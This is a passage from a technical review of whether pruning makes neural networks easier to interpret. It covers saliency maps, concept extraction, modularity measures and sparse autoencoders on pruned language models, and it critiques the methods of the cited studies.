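- ResNet-50 had one at 25.8%.
- SwinV2, a transformer, had a partial one at 50%, where one of the scores got worse.
- ViT-B/32, the other transformer, had none, and its scores for integrated gradients generally fell.

The two ResNet figures do not match the stated schedule, which would reach 20% after one round and 36% after two, so the exact levels are doubtful. The best pruning level also depended on the test. When Cassano and colleagues used features from the same ResNet-18 to locate objects without labels, the network did best at 85% pruning.

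In the convolutional networks, the map scores generally held steady or rose as accuracy fell at high sparsity. A map can therefore match the object's outline more closely while the classifier becomes less accurate. The outline also doesn't show which parts of the image the network used. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a tench, a freshwater fish, as a sturgeon before pruning, then as a chameleon and finally as a Komodo dragon as sparsity increased. Its maps shifted to the texture of the scales and a net, which helps diagnose the error even though the maps focus less on the fish.

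In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) had people judge the explanations, collecting answers to 37,500 tasks on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 on ImageNette, then repeatedly removed small weights and retrained. They pruned only the convolutional layers, which hold about a tenth of VGG-16's weights. A compression rate of 2 leaves half of the weights in those layers, and a rate of 32 leaves one in 32, so compression 2 removed only about 5% of the whole network's weights.

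In a preliminary study, participants saw an image with two Grad-CAM maps, one from the dense network and one from a pruned network, and chose the more "reasonable" algorithm. All the networks had classified these images correctly, so accuracy on them could not affect the choice. At compression 2, participants rated the two equal in 38.7% of answers and favoured the pruned network in 53.4% of the rest, a lead of only about four percentage points across all answers. At compression 32, they favoured the pruned network in 47.1% of the answers that expressed a preference.

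Two larger experiments again favoured compression 2. In the first, participants compared maps from networks at compression rates 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a five-point scale. Agreement between them was very low, at 0.086, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the second, participants saw only the 10% of pixels that a map marked as most important and had to name the object. They did better with maps at compression 2 than with those of the dense network, and the network's own accuracy also rose. This is better evidence than a preference because the answers could be wrong. However, people can recognise an object from pixels that did not determine the network's prediction.

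A more attractive map can also be less informative. In a human study in *Grad-CAM* (2016), participants had to identify which of two objects in a picture a map was explaining. They were right 53.3% of the time with Deconvolution maps and 44.4% with Guided Backpropagation maps, although the paper describes the Guided Backpropagation maps as more aesthetically pleasing.

### Whether pruned networks rely on the same concepts

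The ImageNette study also extracted concepts with CRAFT, a method that cuts patches from images the network assigns to one class, breaks their activations down into a few recurring components, and ranks each component by how much changing it affects the output. For parachutes, the dense network's top concept was brightly coloured canopies against a clear sky. This concept largely survived pruning to 20% sparsity. From 30%, canopies began to share components with water and folds of fabric, and at 70% most of the lower-ranked concepts were mixed or irrelevant.

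Accuracy at 70% sparsity was still 84.0%, so pruning may have harmed interpretability before it harmed accuracy. The study's explanation, that pruning forces different patterns into fewer components, resembles the argument from crowding. But crowding would be surprising at 30% sparsity in a ResNet-18 with only ten classes to tell apart. The evidence is also thin, since it covers one class and the researchers judged the patches by eye. They may have seen differences that would appear between any two separately trained networks.

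In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* (2023), Ghosh and Batmanghelich asked whether pruned networks rely on the same concepts and pixels as the original. They pruned a ResNet-50 trained on 200 bird species and an Inception-V3 trained on skin lesions, removing 10% of the remaining weights per round. After each round, they trained a simple model to predict named concepts from the network's activations, and another to predict the class from those concepts. They explained each class by the three concepts with the largest weights in the second model.

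The lists of concepts changed as pruning went on. For the house sparrow, the dense network's list was a grey breast, black upperparts and brown as the main colour, but with 23% of the weights left, it was a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. For malignant lesions, the list after pruning included a typical pigment network, which is not a sign of malignancy. The Grad-CAM maps spread from the birds to the background. Ghosh and Batmanghelich conclude that heavily pruned networks stop relying on the relevant concepts and pixels.

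However, their bird classifier had largely failed by then. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 48% with about 28% of the weights left, whereas Frankle and Bau's ResNet-50 kept its accuracy until only 16.8% of its weights were left. The result fits both the no-effect hypothesis and the harm hypothesis. Some concept lists were also implausible at lighter pruning. With 72.9% of the weights left, the top three concepts for the white pelican were a yellow belly, yellow underparts and yellow as the main colour. Many bird concepts occur together, so a small change in the activations could shift a concept model's weight from one concept to another. The paper doesn't report fitting the concept models to a second dense network, which would have shown how much the lists vary without pruning.

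The concept-based model was also less accurate than the dense network, at 75.7%, but it lost less accuracy under pruning and still reached 66% when the network had dropped to 48%. This is probably because the activations still contained information about the birds that the network's final layer no longer used well. If so, the list of concepts explains the decisions of the concept-based model and not those of the pruned network. Ghosh and Batmanghelich instead take the result as a sign that pruned networks use the concepts.

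## Whether pruning divides a network into separate modules

Pruning could help by dividing a network into modules that people can study one at a time, even if single units remain as hard to interpret as before. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *Seeing is Believing* that such a division might make interpretation much easier. A module is a group of units with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. This definition refers only to weights, so researchers need a separate test to find out whether each module also does a distinct job.

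### Measuring how easily a network divides

To look for modules, researchers treat the network as a graph. Each unit is a point, and each weight is a line between two points, with a strength equal to the weight's absolute value. They then divide the units into k groups, X₁ to X_k, and measure how much connection strength runs between groups. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, use the normalised cut:

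n-cut = ½ Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the connections that leave group i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the connection strengths at each unit in the group, so a connection inside the group counts twice and one that leaves it counts once. A low value means that the groups are nearly separate. Without the division by volume, the cut with the lowest value would often split off just one weakly connected unit. The division gives such a cut a high value, because all of a lone unit's connections leave its group, which makes its fraction 1, the maximum.

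Suppose units a and b feed units c and d with these weights:

- a to c: 0.8
- b to d: 0.8
- a to d: 0.2
- b to c: −0.2

If a and c form one group and b and d the other, the connections between the groups have a total strength of 0.4. Each unit's connections have a total strength of 1, so each group has a volume of 2, and the normalised cut is ½(0.4/2 + 0.4/2) = 0.2. Deleting the connection from b to c leaves a strength of 0.2 between the groups and lowers each volume to 1.8. The normalised cut falls to ½(0.2/1.8 + 0.2/1.8), or about 0.11. Deleting the connection from a to d as well would reduce it to 0.

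A large network has too many possible divisions to check them all, so Hod and colleagues approximate the best one by spectral clustering. This method computes k eigenvectors of a matrix built from the connection strengths. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every unit, and the method groups units whose numbers are similar. In the four-unit network before pruning, the first eigenvector assigns the same number to all units. The second assigns 1 to a and c and −1 to b and d, so the method groups a with c and b with d, as in the division used above.

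### Why the comparison needs shuffled weights

A lower cut after pruning is weak evidence that a network has learned separate modules, because any sparse graph is easier to cut. A graph with few enough connections falls into unconnected pieces even if the connections are placed at random. A fairer comparison is with a network that has the same weights, including the zeros, in shuffled positions.

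The four-unit network is small enough to go through every possible shuffle and find the best division into two groups each time:

| Network | Actual normalised cut | Average over all shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| After deleting one connection | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The shuffled networks become easier to cut too, so some of the fall from 0.20 to 0.11 comes from sparsity alone. The actual network also has a lower cut than the shuffled average in both rows, which means that it was already fairly modular before pruning. Magnitude pruning sharpens such a division whenever the weakest weights are the ones between groups. (With only four units, a third of the shuffles do as well as the actual network. In a large network, a tie of this kind would be very unlikely.)

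The same caution applies to *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025), which pruned randomly wired classifiers of chest X-rays. Modularity, a related measure of how well the wiring divides into communities, rose under all three pruning rules and for all three kinds of random wiring. Global efficiency, which is higher when the paths between points are shorter, fell overall. Removing connections can never shorten a path, so the fall in efficiency is not very informative. The rise in modularity may also come from sparsity alone, which only a comparison with equally sparse shuffled wiring could rule out.

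Even a network that is easier to cut than its shuffled copies may have no natural modules. For example, cutting a chain of 100 units, each connected only to its neighbours with strength 1, in the middle gives a normalised cut of about 0.01. This is far lower than would be possible with many more connections arranged at random. But cutting the chain a few units to the left or right works almost as well, so the two halves are not meaningful parts. Something similar could happen in an image network whose units read overlapping patches of the picture.

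### What training, pruning and dropout each contribute

In 2021, Filan and colleagues, whose work Hod and colleagues extend, found that trained networks are typically easier to cut than newly initialised ones, and often easier to cut than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Training changes both the sizes of the weights and their arrangement, and the first comparison does not separate these effects. The second holds the sizes fixed, so it gives better evidence that training arranges weights into groups, though its result is weaker because it does not always hold.

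Their first paper, from 2020, which the 2021 one replaced, reported that pruned networks were much more modular when they had been trained with dropout. Dropout switches off random units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. It is separate from pruning, so anyone who compares a pruned network trained with dropout to a dense one trained without it could mistake an effect of dropout for an effect of pruning.

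It is less clear why dropout has this effect. Hod and colleagues note that dropout encourages a network to store the same information in several units, and that clustering will probably group these near-copies because their weights are similar. A network could then look modular because it contains duplicates, which is less interesting than having parts that do different jobs.

The pruning method can also affect which groups appear. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) treats the components of language models as points in a network and sorts them into communities. With block-based pruning, components had fairly distinct roles, either as hubs within one community or as links between several, whereas with channel-based pruning, connections across communities were uniformly high. A division that changes with the pruning method reflects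 the method as well as the model.

### Whether separate modules do separate jobs

In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues distinguish graphical clusterability (how well the graph divides into groups) from local specialisation (whether those groups do comprehensible parts of the overall task).

Groups of units in a network can match the parts of a task when those parts are obvious. Hod and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of two narrow digits side by side to output the last digit of their sum. When the researchers grouped the first-layer units, almost every group responded mainly to one half of the picture, and more selectively than random groups did.

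For ordinary image classifiers, Hod and colleagues used ablation: they set all weights into and out of one group to zero, recorded how far accuracy fell, and compared this with the fall for 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. A group counts as important if removing it lowers accuracy a lot, and as coherent by class if accuracy falls much more for some classes than for others. They also generated an image to activate each whole group as strongly as possible, because they expected units with related functions to respond to the same image.

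The table gives their results for groups found by clustering the weights of the whole network. The second column is about 0.98 by chance and rises when unusually many groups rank near the top for importance. In the other columns, 1 means that groups score the same as random ones on average:

| Network and data | Unusually important groups | Average importance | Average coherence by class | Average response to one image |
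|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |

Every network has more highly important groups than chance would produce, but in three of the five the average group matters less than a random group. Coherence by class is below 1 in all five networks. If each module handled its own classes, removing one should have hurt those classes far more than the others, but it seldom did.

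Hod and colleagues conclude that groups are reliably coherent with respect to features of the input, though not with respect to classes. The evidence is modest for groups found from weights. Their highest average, for VGG-19 clustered one layer at a time, was 1.10, which corresponds to a response about a fifth stronger than that of random groups. The averages reached 1.33 and 1.38 on CIFAR-10 when the researchers grouped units by how strongly their activations correlated. But units that tend to be active together should be easy to excite with one image, so some of that result comes from how the groups were chosen.

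To check whether duplicate units explained their results, Hod and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network again without dropout or weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This should have left fewer duplicates. The average importance of groups rose from 0.68 to 1.03 and their coherence by class from 0.41 to 0.99, so duplicates were probably not the whole explanation. Because the check changed dropout and weight decay together, it cannot separate their effects. The results also suggest that dropout can make a network easier to divide into groups without making the typical group more specialised.

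None of these ablation tests involved pruning. They show that some specialised groups in a dense network can be found from its weights, but not that pruning creates more of them or makes them easier to find. The closest evidence from a pruned network comes from Zhang's vision transformer, whose weights became more modular although its circuits did not shrink. Repeating the tests of Hod and colleagues on a network before and after pruning would address the question more directly.

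### How separate the groups have to be

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) suggests why a lower cut may not be enough. In a hand-crafted example, three measures of specialisation all rose as two sub-networks became more separate. But a network with fairly high structural modularity could still have almost no functional modularity, and only very sparse connections between the sub-networks ensured that they specialised.

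A few connections can carry a lot of information. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 internal connections and ten connections run between them, all of strength 1. Each group has a volume of 2,010, so the normalised cut is only 0.005. Yet if one group recognises digits, those ten connections are enough to pass its scores for all ten digits to the other. A researcher who studied the second group alone would miss where that information came from.

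Conversely, a network can do separate jobs even when its weights are not divided into separate modules. In the earlier example with two features rotated by 30°, the network does two separate jobs, although both hidden units carry both features. Grouping each feature's input and output with the hidden unit that carries most of it gives a normalised cut of about 0.37. Pruning and retraining reduce the cut to 0 without changing what the network computes, so they make a separation that already existed visible in the weights.

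*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for such hidden modules without pruning. It rotates or reflects a network's activations and checks whether modular structure appears in the new coordinates. If this approach works on many networks, a high cut between single units is poor evidence that a network lacks modules, and a fall in the cut after pruning may be partly due to features aligning with single units.

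### Training a network to be modular

Another approach is to encourage modules during training. Liu and colleagues note that standard training does nothing to place related units near one another, because reordering the units in a layer changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties on weights. They assign each unit a position in space, penalise long connections more than short ones, and swap units during training to shorten connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and adds methods for finding the modules and determining what they do. A penalty on length makes a network easier to draw, but it could also produce something like the chain described above, which is easy to cut but has no natural parts.

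Others penalise connections between groups directly. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) describes ordinary pretrained models as highly unclusterable. This can be consistent with Filan and colleagues' findings, because a network can be easier to cut than its shuffled copies and still be very hard to cut. Golechha later withdrew a newer version of the 2024 paper. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar penalty leads networks to learn different, disjoint and smaller circuits, though smaller size on its own is only an efficiency effect.

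Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, argue that penalising connections between groups reduces accuracy and does not give the groups meaningful roles. They also cite an earlier experiment in which groups trained this way did not reliably become more specialised than groups in ordinary networks. This lack of specialisation is a more serious problem for interpretability than the loss of accuracy. The loss probably depends on the method and the task, since Filan and colleagues had found little of it with their own methods in fully connected networks.

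Rossigneux and Haroun make groups of units compete for images instead of constraining the weights. They divide a layer of 512 units into 4, 8 or 16 modules. For each image, the network keeps only the module with the strongest overall activation and sets the rest to zero. One extra loss term rewards having one clearly strongest module for each image, and another rewards using all modules about equally often. Without the second term, a module that started slightly ahead could be selected for more images, get more training as a result and eventually be selected for every image.

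On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance, although the competition did not use class labels. So modules can specialise recognisably even when nothing pushes the weights between them towards zero. However, this sparsity is in the activations, and a module that processes images of dogs may still consist of polysemantic units.

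Specialised modules may also depend on each other. Rossigneux and Haroun trained a control network with the same competition terms but kept all modules on during training and selected a single one only afterwards. Its modules also specialised by class, but they had become dependent on one another and did not work well alone.

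## What pruning does to the features of trained language models

Researchers who study pruned language models mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features, rather than examining single units. They can apply an SAE trained on the dense model to the pruned one and check whether it still works, or train a new SAE on the pruned model and check whether its features are easier to understand than the dense model's. Only a new SAE can show whether pruning has made the model's own features clearer, but most researchers test only whether the old one still works. Reusing the old SAE mainly saves the expense of training a new one and repeating the analysis whenever a model is compressed.

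### How far pruning shifts the activations

An SAE is trained on the dense model's activations, so it should keep working as long as pruning leaves those activations roughly unchanged. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) express this idea mathematically in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*. A layer with weight matrix W turns an input x into the activations Wx. If pruning changes W by ΔW, the activations shift by δ = ΔWx. They call the average squared length of this shift the perturbation energy, ε².

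For a unit that loses two weights, w₁ and w₂, the shift is −(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Squaring this and averaging over the data gives

w₁²E[x₁²] + w₂²E[x₂²] + 2w₁w₂E[x₁x₂]

Here E stands for the average. The matrix Σ collects all such averages, with the mean square of each input on its diagonal and the average products of different inputs elsewhere. Adding up the costs of all units in the layer gives

ε² = E‖ΔWx‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

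The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries, and each of these is the cost for one unit.

If the inputs are uncorrelated, in the sense that their product averages to zero, the last term of the two-weight formula disappears. Removing a weight of 0.3 on an input with a mean square of 4 then produces a mean squared output error of 0.3² × 4 = 0.36. Removing a weight of 0.5 on an input with a mean square of 0.25 produces an error of 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.0625. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.3 weight, which produces almost six times as much error. Wanda multiplies each weight by the size of its input, so it removes the 0.5 weight.

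Wanda ignores the last term even when the inputs are correlated. Suppose two inputs are always equal, with a mean square of 1, and their weights are 0.5 and −0.5. Their contributions cancel, so the error from removing both weights is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0, but Wanda's estimate is 0.5. SparseGPT uses all of Σ. Gupte and colleagues therefore expect SparseGPT to do the least damage to an SAE and magnitude pruning the most.

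To get from the shift to the damage, they assume that the SAE's output never moves more than L times as far as its input. When pruning shifts the activations by δ, the target of the reconstruction moves by ‖δ‖ and the SAE's output moves by at most L‖δ‖, so

error after pruning ≤ error before pruning + (1 + L)‖δ‖

This is only an upper limit, so a lower perturbation energy can still come with a larger actual error. The assumption of a fixed L also fails, strictly speaking, for the Gemma models that provide most of the paper's evidence. The public SAEs for Gemma 2 use an activation function called JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 1, moving the input from 0.99 to 1.01 moves the output from 0 to 1.01, and no fixed L covers jumps like this. The formula is still a sensible guide to which weights would cause large errors if removed,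 but it doesn't prove that one pruning method is safer for these SAEs than another.

### What the benchmark scores measure

To score SAEs, Gupte and colleagues use SAEBench, a public collection of tests. Some of these concern reconstruction. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The KL score measures how much the model's predictions change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations:

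KL score = 1 − (divergence with the reconstruction) / (divergence with all activations set to zero)

Divergence here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Setting a whole layer to zero usually ruins the predictions, so even a mediocre SAE scores close to 1. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, for example, zeroing one layer of a pruned model gave a divergence of 10.125. Two SAEs for that layer had divergences of 0.114 and 0.219 and scores of 0.989 and 0.978. The second SAE's divergence was almost twice the first's, but their scores differed by only about 0.01.

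Absorption measures whether a general feature has gaps that more specific features fill. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that start with S. It is active on seven out of ten such words but not on "short", "small" and "sound", which other features cover. Absorption is then 30%, and lower is better. However, the score can also fall because the features that cover those three words stop activating, in which case the SAE misses the words completely.

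The remaining tests intervene on features. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned a shortcut, such as using gender to tell professors from nurses. Suppose its accuracy on a balanced test is 60%, while a classifier trained without the shortcut reaches 90%. If switching off the ten SAE features most closely tied to gender raises the first classifier's accuracy to 75%, the score is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5.

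Targeted probe perturbation checks whether an intervention has side effects. Suppose switching off the ten features most closely tied to book reviews lowers the accuracy of a classifier for books by 30 points, one for electronics by 5 points, and one for household goods by 1 point. The score is the drop for books minus the average drop for the other two, which is 30 − 3 = 27 points, or 0.27.

All of these scores depend on both the SAE and the model. If an SAE trained before pruning scores worse afterward, its dictionary may no longer fit the pruned model, even if concepts are as separate in that model as they were before.

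### Old SAEs on pruned models

Gupte and colleagues pruned four language models to 50% sparsity without retraining and tested them with SAEs trained on the dense versions. They covered Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, in the most detail. The table gives averages over its 26 layers:

| Pruning | Perturbation energy | KL score | Explained variance | Absorption | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted perturbation |
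|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.987 | 0.881 | 0.084 | 0.284 | 0.0450 |
| Magnitude | 52.7 | 0.968 | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.182 | 0.0131 |
| Wanda | 26.5 | 0.987 | 0.863 | 0.079 | 0.250 | 0.0330 |
| SparseGPT | 24.1 | 0.986 | 0.847 | 0.083 | 0.230 | 0.0325 |

Magnitude pruning does by far the most damage. It lowers the KL score by only about 0.02 but cuts the targeted perturbation score by 71%, so measuring only reconstruction would miss most of the harm. With Wanda or SparseGPT, the old SAE reconstructs activations nearly as well as before, but its interventions become weaker, with the targeted perturbation score falling by more than a quarter.

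The results do not support ranking SparseGPT above Wanda, although Gupte and colleagues write that the scores match the theoretical order exactly. Wanda beats SparseGPT on eight of the nine scores they report for Gemma-2-2B, and on seven of nine for the larger Gemma-2-9B. SparseGPT leads on six of seven scores for Pythia-70M, a very small model, and on five of nine for Mistral-7B, with one tie.

Perturbation energy distinguishes magnitude pruning, which has twice as much of it, from SparseGPT and Wanda, but it does not predict which of those two is better for the old SAE. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, SparseGPT had 2% less perturbation energy than Wanda, but the SAE's squared error was 15% higher, even though SparseGPT left the model better at predicting text.

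Even magnitude pruning does not rank worst on every score in every layer, although Gupte and colleagues say that their ordering always holds. In the last layer, absorption was 0.076 after magnitude pruning and 0.172 in the dense model, which would make the most damaged model look the best on this score. Silent features, as in the example above, could explain this.

Gupte and colleagues also report that pruning harms SAEs most in the middle layers, even though the perturbation energy is lowest there. They suggest that changes in early layers accumulate through the residual stream and reach the middle layers. This is plausible, and it would mean that a layer's own perturbation energy does not reliably indicate how much pruning harms its SAE. But which layers are harmed most depends on the metric. After magnitude pruning, the score for spurious correlation removal fell by 57% in the middle layers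 and 18% in the late layers, while explained variance fell slightly more in the late layers.

They then pruned the early layers lightly, at 20% sparsity, and the later ones more heavily, at up to 60%. At the same average sparsity, this improved the model's predictions with both Wanda and SparseGPT. They did not report SAE scores for these models, so it is unclear whether the schedule also protects the SAE.

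### Old SAEs against retrained ones

If an SAE trained on the original model loses some quality after pruning, researchers can train a new one on the pruned model. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* compares the two on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, both pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda, and concludes that retraining is unnecessary. In the residual stream of Gemma's layer 12, the old SAE scored 0.243 on spurious correlation removal and the new one 0.047. Absorption was 0.106 for the old SAE and 0.355 for the new one.

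However, the new SAE was far from sparse. On an average token (a word or word fragment), 4,659 of its features were active, compared with 82 for the old SAE. This model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so 2,304 independent directions are enough to describe any activation exactly. The new SAE used about twice as many and still left 12% of the variance unexplained. Its training had evidently failed to find sparse features, and almost any working SAE would do better on tests that switch off ten features at a time.

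The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether retraining is worthwhile, and none about whether the pruned model's features are clearer than the dense model's. The new SAE's poor absorption score is also not evidence that pruning made features worse. The comparison has a further problem for the output of the feed-forward layer, where the tests must have differed in the text or the model, because the model's loss without any SAE is 5.056 in the results for the old SAE and 3.125 in those for the others.

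The same study also pruned the SAE itself. Removing a quarter of its weights left explained variance in the residual stream at 0.867, and removing half lowered it to 0.828. This pruning makes the SAE more efficient to store and run.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, also tested SAEs trained before pruning, and their results show why good reconstruction can be of little use. They used Wanda to prune Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-weight model, to 50%. The share of variance that the model's public SAE left unexplained rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. On this basis, they recommend reusing SAEs after pruning with Wanda.

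But pruning broke the model, raising its perplexity from 64 to 34,020. A perplexity of 64 means that the model predicts text about as well as if it were choosing between 64 equally likely tokens each time. Describing the activations of such a badly broken model is a very easy test for an SAE.

A few very large activations may explain the high score. Suppose one of 1,152 activations has a standard deviation of 100 and each of the others has a standard deviation of 1. The large activation has a variance of 10,000, and the others have a total variance of 1,151, so an SAE that reproduces only the large one explains about 90% of the variance. Pruning could scramble the other activations without much effect on the score.

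### Matching features before and after pruning

To study the pruned models' own features, Borobia and colleagues trained new SAEs on dense and pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They pruned the models by magnitude or with Wanda, up to 60% sparsity, and did not retrain them. Each SAE had eight times as many features as the layer had dimensions and kept only the 64 most active features on each token.

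They then looked for features that appeared in both dictionaries. They compared features by the cosine between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Two features matched if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine was at least 0.7, an angle of about 46° or less. They say a dense model's feature "survives" if it has a match in the pruned model.

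More features survived under Wanda than under magnitude pruning. At 30% sparsity in Gemma 2, the shares were 79% and 21%. Borobia and colleagues conclude that Wanda preserves both the model's performance and its internal features. For Gemma 3, however, their own figures contradict the claim about performance:

| Gemma 3 1B | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda | Features matched, magnitude | Features matched, Wanda |
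|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% sparsity | 94 | 286 | 73% | 84% |
| 30% sparsity | 333 | 822 | 52% | 67% |
| 60% sparsity | over 1,000,000 | 110,751 | 1% | 17% |

Magnitude pruning gave Gemma 3 a lower, and so better, perplexity than Wanda did at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. Wanda was better only once both pruned models had become useless. At moderate sparsity, the Wanda-pruned model therefore had more surviving features but was the worse language model. Either the surviving features matter little for prediction, or the match rate does not measure survival very well.

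The most surprising result concerns how often features are active. Borobia and colleagues sorted the dense model's features into five equal groups by frequency and found that rare ones survived far more often:

| Model and pruning | Rarest fifth | Most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3, Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 2, Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
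| Llama 3.2, Wanda, 30% | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2, Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2, magnitude, 50% | 77.2% | 1.5% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, feature survival fell with every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features carry generic information and share many weights, so pruning easily damages them, while rare features rely on more specialised weights. If that were right, pruning would select for specialised features, which could count as an interpretability effect.

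### Whether a shared seed explains the matches

The baseline is a problem. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different random seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched, but 50% to 80% matched between a dense model and a lightly pruned one. They treat the low rate as a noise floor and argue that rates 18 to 29 times higher must reflect real effects of pruning.

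If changing only the seed destroys more than 96% of the matches, changing the seed and also pruning the model should not leave most of them intact. The dense and pruned dictionaries most likely stayed similar because they shared a seed. Borobia and colleagues write that they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between conditions. This suggests, though they do not say so explicitly, that both dictionaries started from seed 0 and so from the same random directions.

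This explanation is an inference from the match rates and that description of the method, and none of the studies here tests it for pruned models. Geometry shows how it could work. Suppose a feature starts in the same direction in both dictionaries, and training turns it so that its cosine with the starting direction is c. If the two dictionaries turn it in unrelated ways, the changes will be almost at right angles, since the space has over a thousand dimensions, and the cosine between the two trained features will be about c². A feature with c = 0.84 would count as a survivor, because 0.84² is about 0.71. Without any training, every feature would match because both dictionaries would still have the same starting directions.

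Other work on SAEs makes this more plausible. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) tested a type of SAE that was supposed to learn the same features in every run, and traced its stability to shared starting directions. Ordinary SAEs also became much more alike when they started from the same directions. A measure of the difference between runs fell from 0.200 to 0.112 on a small language model and from 0.433 to 0.068 on an image model.

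In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed that an SAE's feature directions stay close to their random starting values while its error falls. When they forced every direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, the SAE did almost as well on standard tests as an unconstrained one.

A shared start would also explain why rare features seem to survive. In the SAEs that Borobia and colleagues used, training adjusts a feature's direction only on tokens where it is among the 64 most active. In the main Gemma runs, each SAE was trained on at least 41 million activations, counting repeats. Training could adjust a feature active on one token in 100 on about 410,000 of those, but a feature active on one token in 10,000 on only about 4,100. Rare features would therefore tend to stay closer to their starting directions,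 and so to their counterparts in SAEs with the same start, whatever pruning did to the model.

The pattern reverses when SAEs are compared across seeds, where frequent features are more likely to reappear than rare ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 from different seeds and recorded how often each feature reappeared. Features that almost always reappeared were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for features that almost never reappeared. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rare features are especially robust, though it is not a direct refutation, because GPT-2 is a different model and was not pruned.

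The SAEs in the pruning study were also unusually inconsistent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features reappeared about 75% of the time at the same cosine threshold, and the result hardly changed when they allowed each feature only one match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose report that 30% of features were shared across seeds on Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, and that smaller models had higher shares. The pruning study's 1.1% to 3.9% is very low by comparison for models with one or two billion weights. Borobia and colleagues trained on activations from 1.5 million tokens, while Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million, so many of the features in the pruning study may have stayed close to their random start.

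Match rates fall as sparsity rises, so pruning clearly has some effect on them. If both SAEs start from the same point and are trained on nearly the same activations, they should end up nearly the same, and they should differ more as pruning changes the activations more. The match rate would then roughly measure how much the activations have changed, but not how many features the pruned model still has.

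Borobia and colleagues could easily check this, because they trained at least three seeds for each condition and could compare the dense dictionary from seed 0 with a pruned one from seed 1. If the match rate fell to around 3%, the shared seed would account for nearly all of the apparent survival. Until someone makes this comparison, it is risky to follow their advice that rare features, including ones relevant to safety, are likely to survive pruning.

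### Whether surviving features matter more

A feature's direction may survive although the model makes little use of it. Borobia and colleagues therefore compared the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst. For each one, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, left out that single feature, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The average divergence was nearly identical for both groups:

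| Model | Best-matched features | Worst-matched features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, dense | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 3, Wanda, 30% | 0.268 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 2, dense | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2, Wanda, 30% | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.2, dense | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.2, Wanda, 30% | 0.565 | 0.566 |

They conclude that whether a feature survives pruning does not predict how much it matters to the model's output, but their measurement probably could not have shown a difference. Replacing the activations with a reconstruction already changes the predictions, whichever feature is left out, because the SAE for dense Gemma 3 leaves about 37% of the variance unexplained. Most features are also inactive on any given token, and leaving out an inactive feature changes nothing.

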